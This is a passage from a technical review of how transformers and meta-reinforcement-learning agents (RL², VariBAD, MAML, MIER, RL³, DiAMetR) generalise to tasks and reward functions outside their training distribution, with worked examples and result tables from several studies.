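ŵ = Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²) / Σᵢ exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

Here wᵢ is the i-th training list, Eᵢ is its total squared error on the examples so far, and σ² is the noise variance. If the prior is instead the whole normal distribution, the best estimate is ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a pull towards zero:

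ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

The matrix X holds the inputs so far, y holds the outputs, and I is the identity matrix.

An example with a single weight shows the difference. Suppose the training tasks have weights −1 and 1, and a new task has weight 2. The network is given four examples, each with input 1 and output 2. The total squared error is 4 for the weight 1 and 36 for the weight −1, so the odds in favour of 1 are e^64 and the estimate based on the training weights is 1.00. Ridge regression gives 8/4.25 = 1.88. More examples would bring the ridge estimate closer to 2, while the estimate based on the training weights would stay at 1, much as the forecast for the lever that always pays stayed at 0.7.

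With up to about 64 training tasks, the network's predictions closely matched the exact Bayesian answer under a prior containing only those tasks. They were nearly optimal on those tasks and poor on new ones. With more training tasks, the predictions moved towards those of ridge regression and were much better on new tasks than exact Bayesian inference that considered only the training tasks.

To locate the change precisely, Raventós and colleagues kept the number of tasks fixed and trained on more examples of each. Extra training brought the network closer to the exact answer for its training list when the number of tasks was below a certain threshold, but closer to ridge regression when it was above. This second result is unexpected because the exact answer for the training list has the lowest training loss.

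| Network | Weights per task | Threshold number of training tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Small (4 layers, 64-dimensional embeddings) | 8 | about 2^11.5, or 2,900 |
| Base (8 layers, 128-dimensional embeddings) | 8 | about 2^14.5, or 23,000 |
| Large (12 layers, 256-dimensional embeddings) | 8 | roughly 2^14, or 16,000 |
| Large | 16 | roughly 2^15, or 33,000 |
| Large | 32 | roughly 2^16, or 66,000 |

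The large network had different training settings, so its first row is not a clean comparison with the base network. Across its three rows, the threshold grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Covering the space of possible weight lists evenly would instead require the number of training tasks to grow exponentially.

Above the threshold, the network solves new tasks because it departs from the Bayesian answer under the literal prior set by its training tasks. Even with tens of thousands of training tasks, that answer is clearly worse than ridge regression on new tasks, so a network can't match both. The networks that matched ridge regression had a higher training loss than the Bayesian answer would have given.

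Raventós and colleagues trained the small network for four times as many steps and its threshold did not move, which is evidence against insufficient training as the explanation. They also tested whether the network was blurring the training tasks together. They compared it with a prior in which each task was replaced by a cloud of similar tasks, using the cloud width that worked best on new tasks. From 2^13 tasks upwards, the network did better than this blurred prior.

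Their preferred explanation is implicit regularisation, a tendency of training to favour some solutions over others that fit the data better. Two results fit this idea. An explicit penalty on large weights lowered the threshold, the number of tasks needed before the network stopped following its training list, but also worsened performance. Increasing the small network's capacity by making it deeper or wider raised the threshold. Larger networks therefore can't be assumed to generalise more readily, at least when the number of tasks stays the same.

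More training can also undo generalisation. Below the threshold, the small network first moved towards ridge regression, then away from it and towards the exact answer for its list of training tasks. Stopping training at the right moment would have produced a network that did better on new tasks and worse on its training tasks.

The test tasks had probability zero under a prior containing only the M training tasks, but they came from the same normal distribution as those tasks, so they were not substantially novel by the standard of Genewein and colleagues. The network behaved as if its prior were that whole distribution and the training tasks were a sample from it. The same happened with tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, so the result doesn't depend on ridge regression being an easy default.

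### The spread of the training tasks

A long list of tasks can still leave out an entire region. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, separated the number of tasks from their spread. Their tasks are also weighted sums, usually with ten weights, but every weight vector has length 1 and so lies on a sphere. Training tasks come only from a cap of the sphere, meaning all points within a chosen angle of a central point. At 180 degrees, the cap is the whole sphere. Test tasks come from narrow bands at increasing angles from the centre, up to 175 degrees, where each weight vector is nearly the negative of the central one.

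Networks trained on caps up to about 120 degrees did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Networks trained on larger caps had low error everywhere, including on the far side of the sphere. With noise of variance 0.25 in the outputs, this change happened at about 135 degrees. Networks with two, three and ten layers all showed the change at about the same angle.

A cap of 120 degrees covers three quarters of the sphere when tasks have three weights and about 94% when they have ten. The threshold was close to 120 degrees in both cases, so the share of tasks covered can't determine it. Still, the networks that generalised to the rest of the sphere had been trained on most of it.

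Exact inference would not have done even this well. In the noisy version, the posterior for a task outside the cap settles on the nearest weight list inside it, no matter how many examples are given. Without noise, 50 examples determine the ten weights exactly, and no task in the cap fits those examples, so the posterior is undefined, as it was after the payment of −5. Goddard and colleagues found that networks trained on caps of about 45 degrees or more, well below the 120-degree threshold, already beat the nearest-list answer on the far side of the sphere. From roughly the same cap size, the networks also handled weight lists that were shorter, as vectors, than any in training.

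A narrow training distribution acts as a strong prior, which improves predictions on tasks that fit it but worsens them on other tasks. With few examples, the networks trained on small caps beat ordinary least squares on tasks from their own cap, because training had already narrowed the range of likely weights. Networks trained on wider caps performed much like least squares, which assumes nothing about the weights.

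Goddard and colleagues trained 480 networks to see how the spread and number of training tasks interact, varying the cap's angle and using between 4 and 2,048 tasks. With too few tasks, the networks fitted the training tasks but failed on all others, even within the cap. With many tasks from a narrow cap, they learned new tasks only inside the cap. They generalised to the whole sphere only when the training tasks were both numerous and widely spread.

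Similar transitions appeared in classification and in regression on the outputs of small neural networks, at angles between 60 and 135 degrees. But in all these experiments the new tasks had the same form as the old ones, and a general method such as least squares would solve both. Goddard and colleagues cite other studies in which transformers failed when the input distribution changed, or when the test weights were at right angles to all the training weights.

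### Mixtures of function classes

Changes in the form of the task hurt performance much more. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained transformers on tasks from several classes of function, such as weighted sums and sine waves. The network has to identify the class from the examples, then fit a function from that class.

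Having to identify the task class barely reduced the network's accuracy when the class was in its training mixture. In one mixture, every task was a weighted sum of 20 inputs. All the inputs mattered in half of the tasks, and only two mattered in the other half. After 16 examples, a network trained on this mixture predicted about as well on either kind of task as a network trained on that kind alone.

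The researchers then varied how many of the inputs mattered. When the number was very low or very high, the network's predictions were nearly identical to those of the matching specialist network. When around four inputs mattered, its predictions fell between those of the two specialists. This might suggest that the network can combine the classes it knows.

A test with classes that differed more from each other gave evidence against that. The researchers trained a network on straight lines and sine waves in equal proportion, then showed it examples from a weighted sum of a line and a wave. When one of the two dominated, the network fitted that one and made reasonable predictions. When both contributed substantially, its predictions were erratic and did not follow the examples. The first section described a GPT-2 model that continued some curves it had not been trained on well, perhaps because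 they were combinations of training curves. The result with lines and waves shows that such networks cannot combine old tasks in general.

Another experiment tested rarer tasks inside the support. The frequencies of the training waves came from a gamma distribution with mean 1, which gives some probability to every positive frequency. A frequency above 5 turns up only about once in 44 million draws, so a training run of ordinary length may never include one. In that case, the training data is the same as it could have been if such frequencies were impossible. The network generalised well to moderately unusual frequencies, but its performance deteriorated sharply as they became extremely rare.

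These results are compatible with those on the sphere, where the network could use one method for every task, including those left out of training. Here, nothing in training showed the network how to fit a line and a wave at once. Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that in-context learning may depend more on the coverage of the training mixture than on any general ability to extrapolate. A new reward function could resemble the sphere case if it is another setting of familiar features, or the line-and-wave case if it has a form that training never required.

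### Which Bayesian answer a network learns

The largest practical use of this kind of training is predicting from tables, such as medical or financial records. Prior-data fitted networks, which Müller and colleagues introduced, train on millions of artificial tables. They then use the labelled rows of a real table to predict the label of a new row.

Even here, the exact answer must be defined carefully. *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Kobialka, Hülskamp et al., 2026) points out that the new row, though unlabelled, is also evidence about the task. Most earlier work assumed that the network infers the task only from the labelled rows.

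Suppose there are two equally likely tasks. In task A, a feature is positive in 20% of rows and the label is 1 in 10% of them. In task B, the feature is positive in 80% of rows and the label is 1 in 90% of them. Within each task, the label doesn't depend on the feature. If the new row has a positive feature, then even before any labelled rows arrive, the probability of task B is 0.8, and the correct forecast that the label is 1 is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A forecast that ignored the feature would be 0.5. Kobialka and colleagues trained a network on a small problem of this kind, where they could compute both forecasts, and its forecasts matched the one that uses the new row.

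The two answers are the same if the prior is separable, meaning that the distribution of the features is independent of the rule that produces the labels. The leading networks for tabular data use priors that are not separable. The difference between the answers vanishes for typical new rows as labelled rows accumulate, but another problem can remain if the true task lies outside the prior's support.

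This happens, for example, when each row has three independent features of the same kind, and in the real task the features behave as in task B and the labels as in task A. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the real task from task A is then 2.50, all from the features, and its divergence from task B is 1.76, all from the labels. Exact inference favours the task with the smaller total, so with enough data it puts almost all the probability on task B. It then gives label 1 a probability of 0.9, when the real frequency is 0.1.

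The prior included a hypothesis that predicted the labels perfectly, but inference favored another because this one explained the features badly, which the user may not care about. Kobialka and colleagues prove that the resulting loss of label accuracy can be arbitrarily large under a non-separable prior, whereas a separable prior always leads to the best label predictions in its support. Adding irrelevant features to a model can therefore make its label predictions worse, even with exact inference and unlimited data.

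### The parts of the deployment error

Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, derive a formula that brings these sources of error together. It compares the network's average log loss in deployment with that of an oracle, an ideal forecaster that knows exactly which task it faces:

network's loss − oracle's loss = coverage + λ × (amortisation + context + transport) + (1 − λ) × off-support

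The number λ is the share of deployment that one could obtain by changing how often each training task appears. The remaining share, 1 − λ, consists of cases with probability zero under the training prior, including tables larger than any in training and new kinds of task.

- **Coverage** is the average divergence between each deployment task and the nearest task in the support of the training prior. It depends only on the two distributions, so better training can't reduce it.
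- **Amortisation** is the gap between the network's output and the exact Bayesian answer, averaged over the training prior. Training tries to reduce this term and no other.
- **Context** is the cost of not yet knowing the task. Exact inference pays it too, and it shrinks as the network sees more data.
- **Transport** corrects for differences in frequency. It is the covariance, under the training prior, between how much more often deployment draws a case and how large the network's loss on it is compared with the oracle's.
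- **Off-support** applies to the cases that had probability zero. It is the network's loss minus the loss of a forecaster that uses the nearest task in the support.

Coverage, amortisation and context cannot be negative. Transport is negative when deployment favours tasks the network handles well. Off-support is negative when the network does better on a new task than the nearest training task would.

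A small calculation shows how much these signs matter. In training, half of the coins land heads 20% of the time and half land heads 80% of the time. In deployment, nine coins in ten are of the 80% kind, and the tenth always lands heads. A forecaster must give the probability of heads on the first toss. The exact answer under the training prior is 0.5. Compare it with a badly trained network that outputs 0.9:

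| Term (natural logarithms) | Exact answer, 0.5 | Badly trained network, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Amortisation | 0 | 0.511 |
| Context | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| Transport | 0 | −0.659 |
| Off-support | 0.470 | −0.118 |
| Total, with λ = 0.9 | 0.243 | 0.050 |

The badly trained network has a large amortisation error but a much lower total error, because its mistake happens to improve its predictions for the deployment coins. If deployment had favoured the 20% coins, the same mistake would have increased the total error. A low amortisation error shows that training worked as intended, but it doesn't guarantee a low deployment error.

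The regression networks of Raventós and colleagues are an extreme case. If the training prior is the literal list of M tasks, every new task lies outside its support and λ is zero. The amortisation term then drops out of the formula, and the result depends on whether a negative off-support term makes up for the poor coverage. It did above the threshold, but the formula does not predict when this will happen. Where the inputs themselves lie outside anything in training, Hülskamp and colleagues attribute the network's behaviour to the biases of its architecture. How to measure coverage, transport and off-support for table networks on real data remains an open problem.

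### Errors on cases that are rare under the prior

The amortisation error is easier to measure, at least under a simplified prior. Hülskamp and colleagues generated labels with small random neural networks, so that a sampling algorithm could approximate the exact posterior. They ran 24 long sampling chains for each test task and compared the results with forecasts from a table network trained on the same prior. The forecasts were very close on average, but the worst 10% of inputs accounted for 60% to 66% of the remaining error in tables with 64 labelled rows, and over 80% in tables with 1,024 or more.

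Many of the worst inputs lay near the boundary between the two labels. The error was also largest for table sizes that were rare in training. Networks trained mostly on small tables had larger errors on large tables than networks trained on all sizes equally often.

In a further test, the researchers multiplied all the features by 1.5, 2 or 3 to make the inputs unlikely under the prior. This did not change what the labelled rows implied about the labelling rule, so the exact answer remained well defined. For tables with at least 64 rows, the gap between the network and the sampler widened as the features grew. Mishra and colleagues had found a similar failure in a different kind of network, using their ten-number problem.

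For the priors that table networks use in practice, nobody can compute the exact answer. Part of the amortisation error is visible anyway if one trains several networks separately and averages their forecasts:

average error of the networks = error of their averaged forecast + gain from averaging

Averaging the networks' forecasts helps because the networks disagree, and one can estimate the gain from artificial tables alone. Measuring the error that remains, which the networks share, requires the exact answer. If the exact forecast is 0.7 and two networks output 0.6 and 0.8, averaging removes the entire error. If both output 0.8, averaging removes none of it, and comparing them would not reveal the mistake.

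Hülskamp and colleagues used this split to test whether more training eliminates the error. As they increased the number of training tables, the error due to limited data fell roughly in inverse proportion, as theory predicts. Disagreement fell quickly at first, then levelled off beyond about 10,000 tables. After that, the share of real test rows on which two networks chose different labels fell only from 9.1% to 7.6% for one architecture and from 6.7% to 3.7% for another.

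Increasing the network size from 1.5 million to 9 million parameters reduced the share only slightly, from 7.5% to 5.9%. At full size, with 27.5 million parameters, averaging eight networks still beat the average single network on all 38 classification datasets in a standard collection. The gain from averaging barely changed over three stages of training, even though each stage improved every network.

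Hülskamp and colleagues think the remaining disagreement occurs in cases that are rare under the prior, where further training corrects little, as with the long runs of payments in the first section. For the practical priors, they infer this from where the disagreement appears, since nobody can compute how probable a given table is. The test with enlarged features supports this explanation more directly, though only under the simplified prior.

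The networks also disagreed more outside the training range. The researchers compared 30 ordinary datasets with 38 that had more features, rows or classes than the training tables, or whose test rows came from a later period or from different groups. The median divergence between the networks' forecasts was about four times as high on the unusual datasets. The share of rows on which they chose different labels rose from 1.0% to 2.2%, but this increase could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

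This somewhat supports using disagreement as a trigger for caution, but disagreement can't reveal errors that the networks share. All eight had the same architecture and learned from the same artificial prior, so they could easily make the same mistake on a new kind of table.

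## Reinforcement learning agents given new reward functions

An agent has to act to find out what earns reward, so a wrong belief about its task can keep it away from the evidence that would correct the belief. A forecasting network doesn't have this problem, because it gets the same evidence whatever it outputs. In most of the experiments below, the agent has to infer its reward function from the rewards it collects.

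A new reward function can differ from the training ones in its numbers or in its structure, and most published tests change only the numbers. Suppose that in every training task, a simulated robot's reward is minus the gap between its speed and a target speed, and the targets range from 0 to 1 metre per second. A target of 2 metres per second changes only a number. A reward for running as far as possible changes the structure, because running faster now always increases the reward. A penalty for touching a wall would change the structure further, since walls had no effect on reward in training.

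### How RL², VariBAD and MAML adapt

Hoppmann and Scholz treat RL² as the first landmark among methods that adapt through memory, and MAML as the first among methods that adapt through weight updates.

RL² is a recurrent network, like the LSTMs that predicted coin tosses. At each step it receives the current state, its last action and the resulting reward, updates its memory and chooses an action. During meta-training, ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over many tasks. At test time the weights stay fixed, so the network adapts only by updating its memory.

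VariBAD divides this work between two networks. One summarises the agent's experience as a short list of numbers, the task code, with an uncertainty for each. It learns to do this by predicting what the environment will do next. The other, the policy, chooses actions based on the current state and this belief about the task. Both networks have fixed weights at test time.

MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, looks for starting weights from which ordinary learning makes fast progress. On a new task, the agent runs some episodes with the starting weights θ, then changes them:

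θ′ = θ + α ∇J(θ)

J(θ) is the expected total reward on the new task, and the gradient ∇J(θ) gives the direction in weight space that increases it fastest. The step size is α. Meta-training adjusts θ so that J(θ′), the reward after the update, is high on average over the training tasks.

MAML adapts only by updating its weights. RL² and VariBAD instead use a trained memory, which can identify a familiar task within a few episodes. But a learned update procedure may not make sense on a task excluded from training. In MAML, training determines only the initial weights. The update rule is hand-written, and it adjusts the weights toward higher reward on any task that supplies some.

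Researchers call a method consistent if it would find the best behaviour on any task, given unlimited data. By convention MAML counts as consistent, while RL² and VariBAD don't. The review *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025) similarly describes memory-based methods as needing less data and doing well on narrow task distributions, but generalising poorly beyond them.

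### The consistency study of 2021

Consistency is a property in the limit of infinite experience, and deep reinforcement learning rarely satisfies the assumptions behind it. In *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021) measured how much consistency matters with large but finite experience. Their results are mainly of historical interest because they cover small networks and algorithms published between 2016 and 2020, but few later studies separate fixed from updated weights as cleanly.

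In the navigation tasks, the agent starts at the centre of a circle and must reach an unknown goal on its edge. The reward at each step is minus the distance to the goal. The edge is divided into four parts (left, right, top and bottom), and the agent trains on goals in one part and is tested on goals in another. In a sparse version, the reward is zero unless the agent is close to the goal.

The other tasks use simulated bodies. A two-legged "half-cheetah" must run at a target velocity. The targets fall into six ranges between −3 and 3, and negative values mean running backwards. Agents trained on one range faced targets from another, or a different task in which they had to run as far as possible in a given direction. In the last test, agents trained to run in a given direction with the half-cheetah's body had to do so with a four-legged "ant" body, or vice versa.

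To compare results across tasks, Xiong and colleagues defined a consistency score:

score = (reward after adapting − reward of the untrained network) / (reward after training from scratch − reward of the untrained network)

A score of 0 means the agent does no better than a network with random weights, and 1 means it does as well as a network trained from scratch on the new task. RL² and VariBAD were tested both with fixed weights, as is usual, and with all their weights trained further on the new task. The table gives averages over all pairs in which the training and test sets differ.

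| Agent | Navigation | Sparse navigation | New velocities | Velocity to direction | Cheetah and ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL², fixed weights | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| VariBAD, fixed weights | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| RL², updated weights | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| VariBAD, updated weights | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

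A negative score means that meta-training left the agent worse off than no training. An idealised calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the untrained network stays near the centre, at distance 1 from every goal, and earns −1 per step. An agent trained on the left walks to the leftmost point and stays there, at distance 2 from a goal on the far right and 1.41 from a goal at the very top or bottom. If training from scratch brings the reward close to 0, the agent scores −1 on the right and −0.41 at each of the top and bottom, for an average of −0.61. The measured score for RL², −0.49, is fairly close to what an agent that ignored its rewards would get.

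Updating the weights raised every score of RL² and VariBAD, so the fixed weights were the main obstacle. But the updates required a lot of experience. The agents had up to 20,000 episodes (2 million steps) on each new navigation task, whereas RL² and VariBAD adapt to familiar tasks within a few episodes. On most new navigation tasks, both also took longer to reach their best performance than a network trained from scratch, because they first had to unlearn behavior from their training region.

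On the velocity tasks, however, meta-trained agents that updated their weights generally learned faster than agents trained from scratch if the new range of target velocities was closer to the training range than to zero. For example, meta-training on velocities from 1 to 2 would help with targets from 2 to 3, while meta-training on velocities from −2 to −1 would slow learning.

### Why MAML failed when rewards were sparse

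MAML's score of 0.00 on sparse navigation follows from its update rule. A policy gradient makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. An agent trained on the left explores only the left, so if the goal is on the right, every reward it collects is zero. The gradient is then also zero, the update leaves the parameters unchanged (θ′ = θ), and the agent explores the left again. Xiong and colleagues found that the gradients stayed at zero throughout adaptation.

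VariBAD with fixed weights had the same trouble. After training with goals on the left, it was tested with goals on the right and followed the same path to the left every time. Once its weights began to change, it wandered and sometimes ended up on the right. The researchers attribute this to two side effects of the updates, neither of which was aimed at finding the goal. The network that produces the task code kept adjusting to the new experience, which changed the policy's input, and the network that estimates future reward also kept changing. The agent's average score was only 0.29.

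Exact inference would not have solved the problem either. If the prior contains only goals on the left, an agent has no reason to look on the right. Once it has searched the whole left edge without finding a reward, the posterior is undefined, as it was after the reward of −5.

In a further experiment, Xiong and colleagues continued meta-training on many tasks from the new region, then tested the agents on other tasks from that region. A score of 1 now meant doing as well as an agent meta-trained there from scratch. VariBAD scored 0.99 on navigation and 0.79 on sparse navigation, and RL² scored 0.84 and 0.71. MAML again failed on sparse navigation, scoring −0.02. Continued meta-training thus worked well for the memory-based agents, but it brought the new tasks inside the training distribution.

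Someone also has to notice that the task is new before switching on the updates. When the updates were left on all the time, performance dipped on some familiar tasks, especially sparse navigation. Automatic detection of unfamiliar tasks was left to future work.

### New numbers and new structures

Only one of these experiments, the step from velocity to direction, changes the structure of the reward. The agent is rewarded for distance covered instead of closeness to a target velocity. This change is mild, because both rewards depend on movement along the same line. New goals and new target velocities change only the numbers in a familiar formula. Swapping the cheetah and the ant changes the body, but the agent is still rewarded for running in a direction.

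With fixed weights, RL² and VariBAD scored higher after this change (0.22 and 0.27) than on new velocities (0.00 and −0.05). The higher scores don't show that they recognised the new structure, because a direction task rewards any movement the right way, so an agent can earn part of the reward with the gait it already has. A velocity task penalises it for the wrong speed. With updated weights, agents that had learned to run one way adapted well to running the opposite way, probably because they could already run.

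Newer tests give a more favourable picture for new numbers. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Aware Virtual Training*, compared nine methods on Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. The arm had to reach a goal position, or push an object to it, without being told where the goal was. In some tests the training goals surrounded the test goals, and in others the test goals lay outside the training region. These are the success rates, averaged over five training runs, for the three methods from 2021:

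| Test | RL² | VariBAD | MAML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, familiar goals | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Reach, new goals between training goals | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Reach, new goals outside the training region | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Push, familiar goals | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Push, new goals between training goals | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Push, new goals outside the training region | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

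RL² and VariBAD still reached most of the new goals without the weight updates that Xiong and colleagues had to add, probably because the training goals covered more of the space around the test goals. The regression networks similarly generalised once their training tasks were spread widely enough. MAML's performance dropped the most on the reaching tasks, although it adapts by gradient descent. Consistency is a guarantee about unlimited data, and it implies little about performance after a limited number of updates.

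The results are worse when the tasks differ in kind. *Meta-World+* (2025) also tested RL² and MAML on ML10 and ML45, two task sets that mix several types of manipulation. Both methods' overall performance was modest, whereas the paper reports that current methods struggle less on ML1, where the tasks are all of one type. In *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (2024), a meta-trained network produced rewards for another agent to learn from. It generalised when only the parameters of a task changed, but struggled with types of problem absent from training.

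Much larger robot models show a similar division. *π_RL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to fine-tune models that turn images and written instructions into movements. This made the models more robust to visual changes and variations in execution, but the gains did not carry over to entirely new objectives. A new manipulation task usually brings new objects and movements as well as a new reward, so these tests show that new kinds of task are hard but do not isolate the effect of a new reward structure.

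### Replacing the learned inference

Some remedies leave the training tasks as they are and change how the agent learns about a new one. The agent can keep updating its weights, but this requires a great deal of new experience. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling* (Mendonca, Geng and colleagues, 2020) introduces MIER, a method that reuses old experience instead. MIER learns a model that predicts the reward and the next state from the current state, the action and a task code. On a new task, gradient descent adjusts the code, and in some tests then the whole model, until the model fits a small sample of new experience. The policy receives the adjusted code.

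If the new task is unlike the training tasks, its code may also be unlike those the policy was trained on, in which case the policy needs more training. MIER generates the data for this by relabelling data from the old training tasks. It takes the recorded states, selects actions with the current policy, and uses the adjusted model to predict what would follow on the new task. When only the reward differs, it keeps the recorded actions and resulting states and replaces only the rewards.

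The running robot shows why this helps. Suppose it was recorded moving at 1.0 and 1.4 metres per second in a task with a target of 0.5. The rewards were −0.5 and −0.9, so the slower moment was better. With a new target of 2.75, the relabelled rewards are −1.75 and −1.35, so the faster moment is now better. The model predicts only one step at a time, which keeps its errors from accumulating over a predicted sequence of steps.

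Mendonca and colleagues trained cheetah agents on target speeds from 0 to 1.5 metres per second and tested them on speeds from 2.5 to 3. With 200 steps of experience for adjusting the model, their method, MIER, did better than every earlier method they compared it with. It also did better when an ant trained to move in directions from three quarters of a circle had to move in directions from the remaining quarter. Performance still fell as the tasks moved further from those used in training. All the new rewards had the same form as the training rewards, while separate tests changed the dynamics by reversing the controls of some joints.

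This remedy replaces the learned inference with gradient descent, so in principle the reward model can fit a new structure as well as new numbers. But it can only fit rewards in the sample that the old policy collects. Relabelling doesn't supply the missing rewards, because the old recordings contain only states that the agent visited in training. If those states included no lava, the relabelled data has none either. MIER also needs a good model, and its advantage didn't appear everywhere. Kim and colleagues measured success rates between 0.45 and 0.65 for it on all six Meta-World tests, including those with familiar goals.

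Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein (2023), in *RL³*, kept the fixed weights of RL² but added inputs that ordinary reinforcement learning computes. While the agent explores a new task, a separate program builds a table of the transitions and rewards seen so far and calculates from it how much future reward each action should bring. These value estimates satisfy

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the best action in the next state)

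Here, s is the state, a is the action, R is the reward, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The network receives the estimates for its current state, the number of times it has tried each action there, and its usual history. With enough exploration, the estimates approach the true values on any task, including one left out of training.

The estimates that RL³ takes as extra inputs made little difference on slot machines and small random problems. When Bhatia and colleagues changed the distribution of the slot machines' payout probabilities, RL² scored 430.2 and RL³ scored 434.9, each with a standard error of 2.8. On random problems with a new distribution of rewards, their closest test to a new reward function, RL² scored 772.8 and RL³ scored 775.9. The estimates helped more over longer periods. When the researchers doubled the time limit on the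 random problems without retraining, RL² scored 1,872 and RL³ scored 1,917.

The large gains came in grid worlds of 13 by 13 tiles with obstacles, slippery tiles and fatal tiles. On grids like those in training, RL³ scored 902 and RL² scored 584. The scores fell to 647 and 283 with more fatal tiles, and to 508 and 319 with the goal always in a corner. Part of RL³'s advantage on new grids was therefore already present on familiar ones. RL³ lost more points than RL² in three of the four variations that lowered the scores, but a smaller share of its score in all four. These variations changed the layout or the dynamics. The penalty for a fatal tile stayed at 100 points, so the tests don't show what the agent would do if a familiar tile started to carry that penalty.

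RL³ replaces only part of the inference. The value program would register a new penalty of any size correctly after a few visits, but the network learned how much weight to give the estimates during training, and values far outside the training range are unfamiliar inputs. The estimates also can't reveal a hazard in advance, because an untried action starts with a value and count of zero. The count marks the action as new, but training mostly rewards the network for exploring new actions when they might lead to the goal.

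### Widening the prior

The other group of remedies adds tasks to training so that fewer test tasks fall outside the training distribution. *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Ajay, Gupta et al., 2022) analyses why a narrow training distribution so badly harms an agent that has to search. In the paper's simplified problem, the agent explores at random until it finds a hidden goal, then returns to it in every later episode. If each exploratory episode ends at goal g with probability d(g), finding g takes 1/d(g) episodes on average. The average search time across training tasks is shortest when d(g) is proportional to the square root of g's frequency in training.

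For example, suppose there are 10 near goals and 90 far ones. If training uses only the near goals, the best strategy visits each of them with probability 0.1, so it finds a near goal in 10 episodes on average and never finds a far one. If far goals make up 1% of the training tasks, the best strategy takes about 13 episodes to find a near goal, three more than before, and about 390 to find a far one. If all the goals were equally common in training, finding any of them would take 100 episodes on average.

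How far to widen the distribution depends on how different the new tasks will be, which designers don't know in advance. Ajay and colleagues therefore trained several RL² policies, each for a different degree of shift. Their method, DiAMetR, first trains a policy on the original tasks and uses that policy's experience to learn a generator that turns random codes into reward functions. An adversary then selects the generated tasks on which the policy does worst, within a set distance of the original distribution, and the policy trains on them. Repeating this with larger distances yields policies that handle more tasks but adapt more slowly to each.

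At test time, DiAMetR uses 250 trial runs on tasks from the new distribution and increasingly favours the policies that get the most reward. For a fair comparison, RL², VariBAD and a related method called HyperX were given 250 runs of fine-tuning. DiAMetR matched or beat all three in simulations where robots had to walk to a target, locate or push an object, or move in the wind. As the test tasks became less like the training tasks, DiAMetR's performance fell, but its lead over the other methods grew.

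These tests changed only the location of a target, apart from the wind, which changed the dynamics. The generator learned from rewards for reaching targets, and for the walking robot it generated targets further and further from the training area. It had no examples from which to produce a penalty for breaking something. DiAMetR widens the prior along dimensions that already vary in training, and choosing among policies based on actual rewards adds a simple form of inference.

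Robustness here differs from the pessimism of inverse reward design. Ajay and colleagues point out that their training objective makes an agent explore more broadly, whereas standard robust methods encourage it to act more conservatively. Broad exploration is appropriate when the agent can't find its target, but it is dangerous when the environment contains hazards such as lava. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that research on agents that adapt with fixed weights has overlooked the safety of their behaviour on new tasks.

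Kim and colleagues invent training tasks in a different way, by mixing the codes of real ones. If training tasks have codes z₁, z₂ and so on, an invented task has the code

z = α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + … , with weights α that add up to 1

Weights between 0 and 1 give tasks that lie between the training tasks, and weights below 0 or above 1 give tasks beyond them. A decoder turns each mixed code into rewards and next states that the policy can train on.

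The method mixes codes rather than rewards. Averaging the rewards for targets of 0.25 and 3.25 metres per second would give the robot −1.5 at every speed in between, and so no reason to prefer any of them. A useful intermediate task should have its own target at 1.75 metres per second. An earlier method called LDM also mixed codes, but Kim and colleagues found that its invented tasks often failed to match the characteristics of real ones.

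They made three changes. The distance between two codes now had to match the difference between the two tasks' rewards and transitions, so that equally spaced targets got equally spaced codes. Given an invented experience, the network had to recover the code that produced it. Another network learned to tell real experience from invented, while the decoder learned to produce experience that this network would classify as real. Removing any part of the method made the invented experience less accurate and lowered the final reward.

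With these tasks in training, success rates on Meta-World were between 0.92 and 0.99 in all six tests. The lowest rate, 0.92, was for pushing objects to goals outside the training region, where RL² had a success rate of 0.38. A cheetah trained on target speeds below 0.5 and above 3 performed nearly as well at five speeds in between as agents trained on those speeds. When body mass also varied between tasks, the method needed protection against errors in the invented next states, and it worked best when it mixed 10% of the invented state with 90% of a recorded one.

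This is strong evidence that invented tasks can fill gaps in a prior. In all the tests, though, the reward was for a speed, a direction, a goal position or running forward. Mixing codes can produce new settings of these quantities, but if no training reward depended on walls, the decoder was never trained to represent such a dependence and could produce one only by accident.

The frequency of the training tasks also affects whether an agent learns to infer anything. *Connect the Dots* (2026) analyses a problem with two actions and two contexts. The rewards for the two actions are 0.6 and 0.4 in one context, and 0.4 and 0.6 in the other. An agent that reads the context correctly always receives 0.6. If the contexts are equally common, an agent that always takes the first action receives 0.5 on average. If the first context makes up 90% of training, the same policy averages 0.58, so reading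 the context adds only 0.02. The paper proves that a standard policy-gradient method learns to follow the context if training is balanced enough, and otherwise acquires a fixed preference for one action and generalises poorly. Adding a few unusual tasks to a large set of similar ones may therefore not change such a preference.

### What the generalisation bounds assume

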